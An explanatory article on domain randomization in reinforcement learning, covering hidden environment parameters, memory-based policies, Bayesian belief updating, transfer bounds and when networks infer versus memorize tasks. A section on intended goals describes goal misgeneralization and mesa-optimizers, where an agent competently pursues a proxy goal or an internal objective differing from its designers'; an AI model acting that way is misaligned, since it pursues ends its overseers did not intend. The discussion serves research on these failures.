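# How domain randomization leads agents to infer their environment, and whether it helps them infer the intended goal

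## Randomized training, memory and hidden environment parameters

Domain randomization is a way of training an artificial agent, most often a robot controller, in a simulator that changes at random from one run of the task to the next. Surface friction, object weight, and the colour or position of the walls may all vary. Engineers adopted the method so that controllers trained only in simulation would work in the real world. As a side effect, agents with some form of memory often learn to work out, from the first moments of a run, which version of the environment they are in, and adjust their behaviour to it.

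### Acting when part of the situation is hidden

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. It is now usually a neural network, and π(a | s) denotes the probability that it picks action a in state s. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward over a run. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The state consists of the arm's joint positions and velocities and the puck's position and motion. An action is a set of target joint angles. The reward is 0 when the puck is close enough to a target spot and −1 otherwise.

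That picture assumes the agent can see everything that matters. When it cannot, the task is partially observable. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI's robot hand turns a block in its palm to a requested orientation. Its policy receives the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block and the remaining rotation. It does not receive the block's weight, which the simulator multiplies by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The heaviest block therefore weighs three times as much as the lightest, but the policy receives the same inputs for both until the hand moves them.

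Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) formalized this kind of situation in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. Their examples are a player who picks up bats of different weights and lengths, and a person who handles cups with different amounts of liquid. The probability of reaching the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the action a and hidden environment parameters μ, written T(s′ | s, a, μ). The value of μ is drawn at random at the start of each instance of the task and stays fixed until the next. An agent that knew μ would face an ordinary, fully observable problem. An agent that doesn't know μ can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over its possible values, and refine it with each observation. The reward function is the same in every instance (the player always wants to swing the bat), so the agent is uncertain about how the environment responds but not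 about what counts as success.

An agent that sees everything in its environment can still face partial observability, because what it doesn't know about new environments works just like a hidden state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has trained in a limited number of zoos and must find the otters in a new one. A hand-drawn map shows the enclosure unambiguously, but the robot learned to read maps from only a few examples and will misread some new ones. It can also peek through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map was the better strategy in every training zoo, but peeking is better in new zoos if the robot's map reading succeeds in fewer than 95% of them.

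### Why robotics randomizes its simulators

Real robots are poorly suited to learning by trial and error. Reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, and random exploration can damage hardware, as Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore train robots in simulation, but simulators are inaccurate. The simulator used to train OpenAI's robot hand applies torque directly to the joints, while the real hand moves them by pulling on tendons. It also treats bodies in contact as rigid, although real ones deform.

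Engineers can correct some of these errors by system identification, which means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real machine. Tobin and colleagues call this slow and error-prone, and it can't add effects that the simulator doesn't model, such as gear backlash or wear. Training can make matters worse, because the learner can exploit the simulator's errors. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) write in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that friction is a common problem because simulators tend to underestimate it, and the resulting policy may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

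Domain randomization takes the simulator's errors as given. The engineers choose a distribution over environment parameters, draw fresh values for each training run, and look for the policy with the best average result. If J(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect under parameters μ, training maximizes

J(π) = E_μ [ J(π, μ) ],

where E_μ is the average over the chosen distribution. Tobin and colleagues put the hope behind this in a phrase: with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". The engineers need not know in which direction their simulator errs, provided that their ranges are wide enough to take in reality, or something that behaves like it. Muratore and colleagues accordingly read the distribution over simulators as a statement of uncertainty.

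The 2017 test of the idea used an object detector rather than an agent. The detector was trained on crude renderings in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, and it located real objects on a real table to within 1.5 cm on average. It was more accurate on simulated images, with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm, but its accuracy on real ones was good enough for a robot to grasp objects. Muratore and colleagues trace the principle to Nick Jakobi's work in the 1990s, which added random noise to simulated sensors and motors.

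By October 2026, transfer to the real world was routine for walking robots trained entirely in simulation with randomized dynamics, according to *Physical AI* (2026) by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Manipulation is harder and typically still requires some real-world data. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to language-model agents that call software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text, faulty motors with temporary software errors, and clutter with irrelevant tools.

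How an agent should respond to randomization depends on what the engineers vary. Robotics researchers usually separate visual randomization from dynamics randomization, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) does. Visual randomization changes textures, lighting and camera placement, and for most tasks the agent should ignore these changes, since a cone's colour doesn't affect where it stands. Dynamics randomization changes the physics. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, and the puck's mass and friction. Ignoring changes like these can hurt performance, since a slippery puck needs a different push from one that sticks. But when Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the length and mass of a pole balanced on a cart, they noted that the best policy stayed the same, because the cart should always move toward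 the side on which the pole is falling.

Work on mazes and games also varies layout and rules. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, placed an agent in randomly generated mazes with randomly placed targets. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, also varied how objects interact. In one task, two objects might vanish when they touched and a new one appear in their place, and the designers could hide this rule from the agent.

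What an agent can infer also depends on how often the parameters are redrawn. Peng and colleagues drew masses and friction once at the start of each run and then held them constant, while sensor noise changed at every step. An agent can infer a friction coefficient that lasts the whole run, but not noise that is gone a moment later. Muratore and colleagues report that drawing parameters once per run is the most common practice, though it has no rigorous theoretical justification. One practical reason for it is that if the cubes in a stack were resized at every step, they would lose contact or cut into one another.

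### Memory, and adaptation with fixed weights

A memoryless policy chooses each action from only the current observation. It can respond to the puck's present speed but cannot compare that speed with the push that caused it. Under randomized physics, such a policy can at best learn behaviour that works tolerably across the whole range. Peng and colleagues say that the memoryless networks of an earlier robot, which pivoted objects in its gripper, learned robust strategies but had little capacity to adapt.

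A memory-based policy can use its history, which holds evidence about μ. A recurrent network updates a set of numbers, z, at each step to summarize past states and actions, so the policy becomes π(a | s, z). A transformer chooses each action using a window of past observations, actions and rewards, called its context. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose a recurrent policy for their robot hand because the first steps of contact can reveal the block's weight. An older alternative trains a separate module to estimate mass and friction and passes the estimates to the policy. Peng and colleagues object that the designers must then decide in advance which parameters matter, whereas a recurrent network can form whatever summary is useful.

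The agent keeps adapting after training ends. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the weights stay fixed after training, but the recurrent network's activations still change with each new input, which lets the agent fit its strategy to a task it has not met before. This is in-context adaptation, improvement during use that comes from changes in memory without changes to the weights. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one sign of it is that performance rises as information about the task builds up in the context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds that the context must carry evidence that lets the agent change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task, so merely conditioning on a prompt does not qualify. For example, a robot hand adapts if it tightens its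 grip after a block slips and keeps it tight for as long as it holds that block, but not if it simply grips every block hard.

Meta-training deliberately develops this ability by training a policy over a distribution of tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two nested loops. The outer loop slowly changes the weights across many tasks. The inner loop runs within a single task, and for a memory-based policy it consists only of changes in memory. The name RL² refers to this nesting, in which a slow reinforcement learning algorithm produces a fast one.

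Adaptation is easiest to see when the agent gets several attempts at the same task. A trial is one attempt, and an episode is a series of trials on the same task. In DeepMind's set-up a trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds and a training episode has one to six trials. When a trial ends, the world returns to its starting position and the agent's memory carries over. When the episode ends, the memory resets as well. The mazes of Duan and colleagues show what an agent gains from this. The best strategy is to explore efficiently on the first attempt and then, with the target's position in memory, head straight for it on the next. (Their paper uses the two words the other way round, with "episode" for the single attempt, which is worth knowing for anyone who turns to the originals.)

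Ordinary domain randomization with a memory-based policy amounts to meta-training with one trial per episode, so the agent must use what it learns about its environment before the episode ends. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, call this combination implicit meta-learning.

### The intended goal and its proxies

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve. Training favours policies that earn high reward in the training environments, but it cannot directly give the agent this goal. More than one goal may be consistent with earning high reward in those environments.

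The standard illustration comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, navigate just as skillfully to the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible.

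"Reach something red" is a proxy goal, which differs from the intended goal but calls for the same behaviour in most training environments. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. An agent that merely flounders in the new maze shows a failure of capability instead. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) concerns behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to have an internal representation of a goal or want red things in any rich sense.

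Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment similar to the thought experiment. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and training gave the agent no evidence about which. The mazes were procedurally generated, so their layouts varied widely, but the goal was always both yellow and a line. In the thought experiment, too, the designers would need to repaint some of the doors to distinguish the two goals, because every door stays red however the walls are rearranged.

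A trained network may itself search through possible actions, plans or strategies for those that score well by some criterion represented within it. Such a network is an internal optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The criterion is its internal objective, or mesa-objective, and may differ from the base objective, which is the reward or loss used to select the network during training.

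In much of the work on randomized training, the agent never has to infer its goal. The policy of Peng and colleagues receives the puck's target position as an input, and DeepMind's agent receives an encoding of what it is supposed to bring about. Both have to learn how their environment works. A memory-based policy in the red-door maze could also learn the position of the walls and the friction of the floor within seconds, and then use that knowledge to reach the wrong object more quickly. It remains an open question whether learning to infer the environment helps an agent infer what its designers want, or instead favours an internal optimizer with its own objective.

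## Why hidden variation rewards a policy that learns from its history

An agent has an incentive to identify its environment because the usual training objective averages reward over environments that look the same at the start. No term in that objective rewards identification directly. The agent earns reward only for the task, such as moving the puck or turning the block.

### From average return to beliefs

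Written out step by step, the average reward that domain randomization maximizes is

J(π) = Σ_μ p(μ) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | π, μ ],

where p(μ) is the probability of drawing μ and H is the number of steps in a run. (For continuous parameters the sum becomes an integral.) The policy can base its action at step t on the history h_t = (s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, …, s_t), but not on μ.

Consider one particular history. Several values of μ could have produced it, and the policy must act in the same way under all of them. The future reward it can expect is therefore

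Σ_μ b_t(μ) · (expected future reward from state s_t under μ),

where b_t(μ) = P(μ | h_t) is the belief at step t. Once μ and the current state are given, the earlier steps have no further effect on what happens next. So the history matters only through the current state and the belief. If two histories end in the same state with the same belief, the same behaviour is best after both of them, however different they were. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step:

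b_{t+1}(μ) ∝ T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, μ) · b_t(μ),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The probability with which the policy chose a_t drops out, because the policy made that choice without access to μ.

A single, fully observable environment always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that once the simulator is randomized, the best policy generally depends on history.

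Sometimes a controller needs memory to work at all. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A number x changes by the rule x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where u_t is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a push, x grows in size by 10% a step, and if a is negative it also flips sign each time. A memoryless linear controller, u_t = k·x_t, multiplies x by a + k at each step, so x shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. That requires k to be below −0.1 when a is 1.1 and above 0.1 when a is −1.1, so no single k works for both. But the controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which uses only the previous value, stabilizes both systems. The previous value tends to have the same sign as the current one when a is positive and the opposite sign when a is negative, so the push tends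 to oppose a·x_t in both cases. This controller contains no explicit probabilities, so useful memory need not take the form of a belief.

### A cube of unknown weight

A gripper must lift a cube that is equally likely to be light or heavy, and the two kinds look identical. A gentle grip succeeds 90% of the time on a light cube and 30% of the time on a heavy one. A firm grip succeeds 30% of the time on a light cube and 90% of the time on a heavy one. The gripper gets several attempts at the same cube.

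A memoryless policy can only pick a fixed probability of gripping gently. The gentle grip succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and so does the firm grip, so any mixture of the two has a 60% chance of success on each attempt.

Now let the policy remember the outcome of its first attempt, a gentle grip. If it succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

P(light | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

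A second gentle grip then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, while switching to a firm grip would give 0.45. If the first attempt failed,

P(light | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

The cube is now heavy with probability 0.875, so a firm grip succeeds with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.825. The first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and fails 40% of the time, which makes the overall success rate on the second attempt

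0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.825 = 0.78.

A policy that knew the weight would succeed 90% of the time. Remembering one outcome therefore raises the success rate from 60% to 78%, which is 18 of the 30 percentage points that knowing the weight would add. If the policy continues in the same way, it succeeds 81.6% of the time on the third attempt.

In this example, the whole history can be compressed into one number, the odds that the cube is light. A successful gentle grip multiplies the odds by 3 and a failed one divides them by 7. For the firm grip, success divides them by 3 and failure multiplies them by 7. The best policy grips gently when the odds are above even and firmly when they are below.

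An ideal policy's prior is the distribution that the engineers chose for randomization. If 90% of the training cubes had been light, the probability that the cube was light after a failed gentle grip would still be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07), or about 56%, and the best second attempt would be another gentle grip.

### When information is worth its cost

Exploration was free in this example, because both grips had the same chance of success at first. Usually an agent has to give up some reward to learn about its environment. The Bayes-adaptive decision process describes that trade by making the belief part of the state. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) define it in *VariBAD*, the new state is the pair (s, b), called a hyperstate. After action a, the next physical state s′ occurs with its average probability under the belief,

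E_{μ∼b}[ T(s′ | s, a, μ) ],

and the belief moves to b′, the result of applying Bayes' rule to what the agent has just observed. The reward is the average reward under the belief. If n steps remain, the best achievable total is

V_n(s, b) = max_a { R(s, b, a) + Σ_{s′} E_{μ∼b}[ T(s′ | s, a, μ) ] · V_{n−1}(s′, b′) }.

An action can add to this total by earning reward now, through the first term, and by changing b′, which affects how well the agent can act later. The optimal policy explores when the gain in later reward outweighs any loss of immediate reward, so the designers do not have to add a bonus for curiosity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the problem back to the 1960s, when Feldbaum studied it in control engineering as "dual control".

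Suppose the gripper has a third option that gives up some immediate success for information. It can heft the cube first, which reveals the weight for certain but leaves only a 50% chance of completing the lift on that attempt. With one attempt, hefting is a mistake, since an ordinary grip succeeds 60% of the time. With two attempts, hefting first yields 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 expected successes, while starting with a gentle grip yields 0.60 + 0.78 = 1.38. With three attempts, the figures are 2.30 and about 2.20. The longer the agent can use what it learns, the more immediate success it should be willing to give up to learn it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a racing example in which the driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the track is, and loses time doing so.

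A Bayes-optimal agent tries to learn about its environment only as far as doing so helps it earn reward. It would make no effort to find out the cube's colour if colour didn't affect the grip. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot cook, which gains nothing from studying the decorations on the kitchen wall. We should therefore expect a well-trained policy to be similarly selective about what it learns.

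Zintgraf and colleagues compare this kind of exploration with a common shortcut, posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as if it were true. In their test, an agent looks for a hidden goal in a grid and gets six attempts of 15 steps each. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in order, and from its second attempt it does as well as an agent that was told where the goal is. An agent using posterior sampling picks a cell, walks there and then picks another, often crossing ground it has already covered, and it needs all six attempts to catch up.

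In that grid, the agent doesn't know the goal's location, which is part of the reward function rather than the physics. The Bayes-adaptive process allows for this because the agent's belief can cover reward functions as well as transition probabilities. But the agent can refine its belief about the reward function only if something it observes depends on the true reward function. In the grid, it observes the rewards themselves.

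Solving the equation exactly is infeasible for most problems. If every state can follow every other, the number of reachable hyperstates grows as |S|^t, where |S| is the number of physical states and t is the number of steps. With ten states, there are ten billion reachable hyperstates after ten steps.

### How training replaces inference with curve fitting

A recurrent policy can resemble the Bayesian solution even though nobody computes those hyperstates when training it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains this by starting from the statistics of the training data.

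Suppose 1,000 training runs each begin with a gentle grip on a randomly drawn cube. About 500 cubes are light, and 450 of those lifts succeed. Of the 500 heavy ones, 150 succeed. So 450 of the 600 runs that open with a success involve a light cube, which is 75%, the same probability Bayes' rule gave above. In those 600 runs, a second gentle grip would succeed about 75% of the time, and a firm grip about 45%. A network that receives only the first outcome can learn these Bayesian values by fitting the average result of each grip after that outcome. It doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule, because the runs with that outcome already contain light and heavy cubes in the proportions the rule gives.

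The same reasoning holds in general. Let θ stand for whatever is hidden in a run, x_t for the observation at step t, and x_{<t} for everything before it. The training loop draws θ from p(θ), generates observations from it, and scores the network on its predictions, but never gives it θ. Averaged over all the runs that share a given past, the next observation follows the distribution

P(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_{<t}) · P(x_t | θ, x_{<t}).

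This is the Bayesian prediction, with each hypothesis weighted by its updated probability. If the network is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the best possible network outputs exactly this distribution. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning probabilistic inference into "a curve fitting problem". Training does the work of inference in advance, over a very large number of runs, and the trained network then only needs to update its memory.

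For this to work, the memory must hold a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. In the cube example, the odds are a sufficient statistic. For a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand, the counts of heads and tails are sufficient. After n_H heads and n_T tails, the chance of another head is (n_H + 1) / (n_H + n_T + 2), so heads then tails should lead to the same memory state as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

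However, training does not force the network to find the most compact summary. It may keep two memory states for the same belief, and networks trained from different random starting points may organize their memory differently. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on trained agents and found nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour in simple choice problems, but memory states that did not match the minimal ones.

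Agents that act are harder to train than networks that only predict, because their own choices determine what data they get. The policy has to improve while it is still learning to interpret its history. The training signal also matters. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to imitate experts who know θ chooses each action with the probability that it is the right one, which is called Thompson sampling. In the cube example, such an agent would still grip firmly a quarter of the time after a successful gentle grip. It would succeed on the second attempt about 71% of the time, compared with 78% for an agent trained on reward.

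Designers may also produce this kind of learning unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with a limited number of memory states that learns from one endless stream of data. Some memory state must keep recurring, and each return to it starts a new stretch of data with a different hidden starting condition. To the network, this is equivalent to a series of randomized tasks. Because nobody chose those tasks, it is hard to control what the network learns to adapt to, and Ortega and colleagues flag this as an open problem for AI safety.

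### What Chen and colleagues prove about the real world

These arguments concern average performance in simulation, but a robot's owner cares about one real environment, where a policy with a good average could still do badly. Chen and colleagues bound this loss, measured as the gap in real-world reward between an optimal policy and the policy that is best on average in simulation. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the gap over H steps can be at most H.

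Their results rest on several assumptions:

- One of the simulators matches the real environment exactly.
- Training finds the best history-dependent policy for a uniform distribution over the simulators.
- In each simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent.

With M simulators, the gap is then at most of order D·√(M³ · H · log(MH)). This bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero in long runs. If, for every pair of simulators, some action in some state leads to noticeably different outcomes, the gap grows only with powers of log H. Chen and colleagues also show that without such a condition, no policy can make the gap grow more slowly than the square root of H in the worst case.

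To see why the theorem holds, suppose some policy falls short of the optimum by at most C in each of the M simulators. Its shortfalls then add up to at most M·C. The policy that is best on average has a total shortfall no larger than that, and since no shortfall can be negative, it falls short by at most M·C in any one simulator. When the simulators differ clearly, a policy can keep C small by trying actions whose outcomes tell them apart, ruling out candidates until one is left, and then acting optimally for that one. The theorem guarantees a level of reward, but the trained policy could reach it without running any such procedure.

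A policy needs both memory and randomized training to learn to adapt to a cube's weight. A policy trained only on light cubes would always grip gently, and would fail on 70% of its attempts with a heavy one. A memoryless policy trained on both kinds averages 0.3 fewer successes per attempt than one that knows the weight, and this gap is the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first. With memory, the gap is 0.3 on the first attempt, 0.12 on the second and 0.084 on the third.

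A similar loss of accuracy occurs in much larger systems. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated humanoids to follow recorded human movements while randomizing wind and gravity. Randomization alone raised the error in joint position from 117.2 to 132.7 on dynamics within the training range, because the policy averaged its behaviour over conditions it could not tell apart. Adding a module that estimated the dynamics from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5, reversing most of the increase.

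The bounds are loose for practical use because they grow with the cube of the number of simulators, or with the square root of that cube times H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, attribute this partly to the use of a uniform distribution, which ignores any data already recorded from the real system. They fit the distribution to that data and prove that it concentrates on the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and the data are sufficient to identify it. In that limit, a policy would no longer need memory to infer the parameters.

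Real randomization ranges are usually continuous, so the number of simulators is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's reward changes smoothly between simulators close to the real world, and they divide their bound by the probability of drawing such a simulator. A wider range is more likely to cover reality, but it also makes each draw less likely to land near it, which loosens the bound. Xu and Tran (2026) add in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that every bound they know of requires a finite set of actions, whereas most robots, including their own cart and pendulum, take continuous commands.

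A small gap in reward doesn't make a policy safe, either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, but the policy that is best on average breaks a safety limit in the real environment. The highest-reward action stays within the limit in simulation and slightly exceeds it in reality.

### Where the theory stops

The largest gap between theory and practice is probably the assumption that training succeeds, which Ortega and colleagues themselves call very strong. Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the best controller with a fixed length of memory, but only when the systems are linear and close to one another, and the starting controller already stabilizes all of them at no more than eight times the optimal cost. Under those conditions a single controller does well on every system, so telling the systems apart helps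 least. In harder cases a policy may never learn to infer its environment, because gathering information brings no reward until the policy can use it.

Capacity also limits what the policy can learn. Its memory has to be large enough to hold a sufficient statistic of the history, and the network has to map each value of that statistic to a good action. The coin is easy because the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so many histories share a memory state. When every history needs its own state, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the run. Ortega and colleagues also warn that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalizes.

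Even a perfect Bayesian agent can go wrong in an environment outside the training distribution. Suppose the cube is glued to the table, so every grip fails. The first gentle failure moves the odds to 7 to 1 for a heavy cube, and the agent grips firmly. That fails too, and the odds return to even. The agent can alternate between these two beliefs forever, because its prior gave no weight to anything except light and heavy cubes, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. A trained network may behave differently. Four failures in a row would occur in only about one training run in 200, so the network would have had little practice at responding to them.

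Randomization can still help outside the training range, though inference apparently contributes less there. When Grigsby and colleagues tested their humanoids on wind and gravity beyond that range, randomization alone cut the error from 194.7 to 151.6. Estimating the dynamics as well lowered it only slightly further, to 145.9.

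## When varied training yields inference, memorization or caution

A policy trained across many environments may learn to infer which environment it is in, memorize the training environments and recognize them later, or learn one cautious behaviour that does tolerably well in all of them. To tell these outcomes apart, one has to test the policy in environments outside the training set and observe how its behaviour changes as its history grows.

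### Three responses to an unfamiliar coin

Suppose a network is trained to predict the next toss of a coin. Half the training coins land heads 20% of the time, and the other half land heads 80% of the time. The network is then tested on a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the first ten tosses give six heads and four tails.

- A cautious network ignores the tosses and gives heads a probability of 50%, the average over the training coins.
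- A memorizing network works out which training coin this is. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. The odds end at 16 to 1, and the network gives heads a probability of about 76%.
- An inferring network treats every bias as possible and uses the counts, which gives (6 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 58%.

After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the inferring network predicts 59.8% heads and the cautious one still predicts 50%. The memorizing network assigns almost all its probability to the 80% coin, so more evidence has made its prediction worse. It does better on coins it was trained on. If the 80% coin gives eight heads in ten tosses, the memorizing network predicts 80% and the inferring one predicts 75%.

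A test on the training coins alone would therefore identify a cautious network, since only that network fails to improve with experience. It would not reliably distinguish a network that memorizes from one that infers, because both improve. Both also follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. The memorizing network's prior gives no weight to coins outside its training set.

This complicates the theory in the previous section. If the training set is finite, like the M simulators that Chen and colleagues assume, the policy with the highest average training reward is one that memorizes. A network that learns from a finite set how to handle new environments therefore has to differ from the policy that maximizes its training reward.

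### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers depart from it once the training set is large enough. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. An input x is a list of eight numbers, and its target y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The transformer receives up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. Training draws on a fixed pool of M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time.

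The memorizing solution compares the examples with all M stored weight lists and averages the lists, giving more weight to those that fit better. The inferring solution is ridge regression, which calculates the weights directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs so far, y the targets, σ² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. The pool of training tasks does not appear in this formula, so it works equally well for tasks outside the pool.

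With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing solution and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools it moved toward ridge regression. To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues kept each pool fixed and trained on more examples per task. For pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra training encouraged memorization. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing solution would have had a lower training error.

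One possible explanation is that the transformer was still memorizing but could no longer tell so many tasks apart. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring each stored task in the memorizing solution into a region around it. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than the blurred solution.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem. A smaller transformer crossed the threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Doubling the number of hidden weights per task from 8 to 16, and again to 32, only roughly doubled the threshold each time, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of weights. If robots behaved similarly,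 a simulator with dozens of environment parameters would not need to sample every combination.

### Why generalization can be transient

A network can also learn to handle new tasks and lose the ability later in training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found this with intermediate-sized pools of training tasks when networks predicted draws from urns of coloured balls, performed linear regression or classified items. They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy on the training data and complexity. The memorizing solution stores every task, so it becomes more complex as the pool grows. Networks tend to learn simple solutions first, but with continued training the memorizing solution's greater accuracy on the pool outweighs its complexity. The time before a network switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the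 number of tasks.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing in a model simple enough to solve. Each training document comes from one of M topics, and a topic is a fixed set of probabilities over V words, like a coin with V sides. The inferring solution counts words, just as the inferring network above counts heads. The memorizing solution requires the M(V − 1) probabilities that define the topics. After N documents of L words each, even an ideal learner still has an excess loss of about

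M(V − 1) / (2NL).

With 512 topics and 32 words, memorizing the topics requires learning 15,872 probabilities. The rule that turns word counts into predictions has only about 32², or 1,024, parameters, regardless of the number of topics. A one-layer transformer therefore learned to count first. As the number of documents grew, it specialized in the training topics and its loss on new topics rose again. Adding topics delays memorization but not counting, so the network can handle new topics for longer.

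Memorization helps because recognizing a known topic is faster than inferring a new one. Identifying one of 512 known topics takes on the order of log 512 words, or about six. For a new topic, the excess loss after t words is about (V − 1)/(2t), so reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 155 words.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a pool of ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the network memorized without generalizing first. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalized first and memorized later. Above 7,000, the researchers expect it to keep generalizing indefinitely.

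The lower threshold seems to depend on which of two parts of the network learns faster, because the part that predicts better early on receives most of the further training. With 94 chains, some networks soon generalized and others never did, depending on their random starting weights. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the generalizing part's learning, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity.

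The upper threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing part, removing one layer from the stage that retrieves stored chains cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten. Gibson and colleagues also confirmed that this part recognizes chains. When they inserted its internal summary of a sequence from one chain while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain.

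It is less certain whether generalization ever becomes permanent. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that, given unlimited data and training, a sufficiently expressive network must eventually memorize any finite pool. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer four times as long and saw no change in its threshold. Both can be right if the smaller transformer lacked the capacity to memorize the larger pools. In that case, a larger policy would need more environments to avoid memorizing them, and the published thresholds would not be safe targets for other systems.

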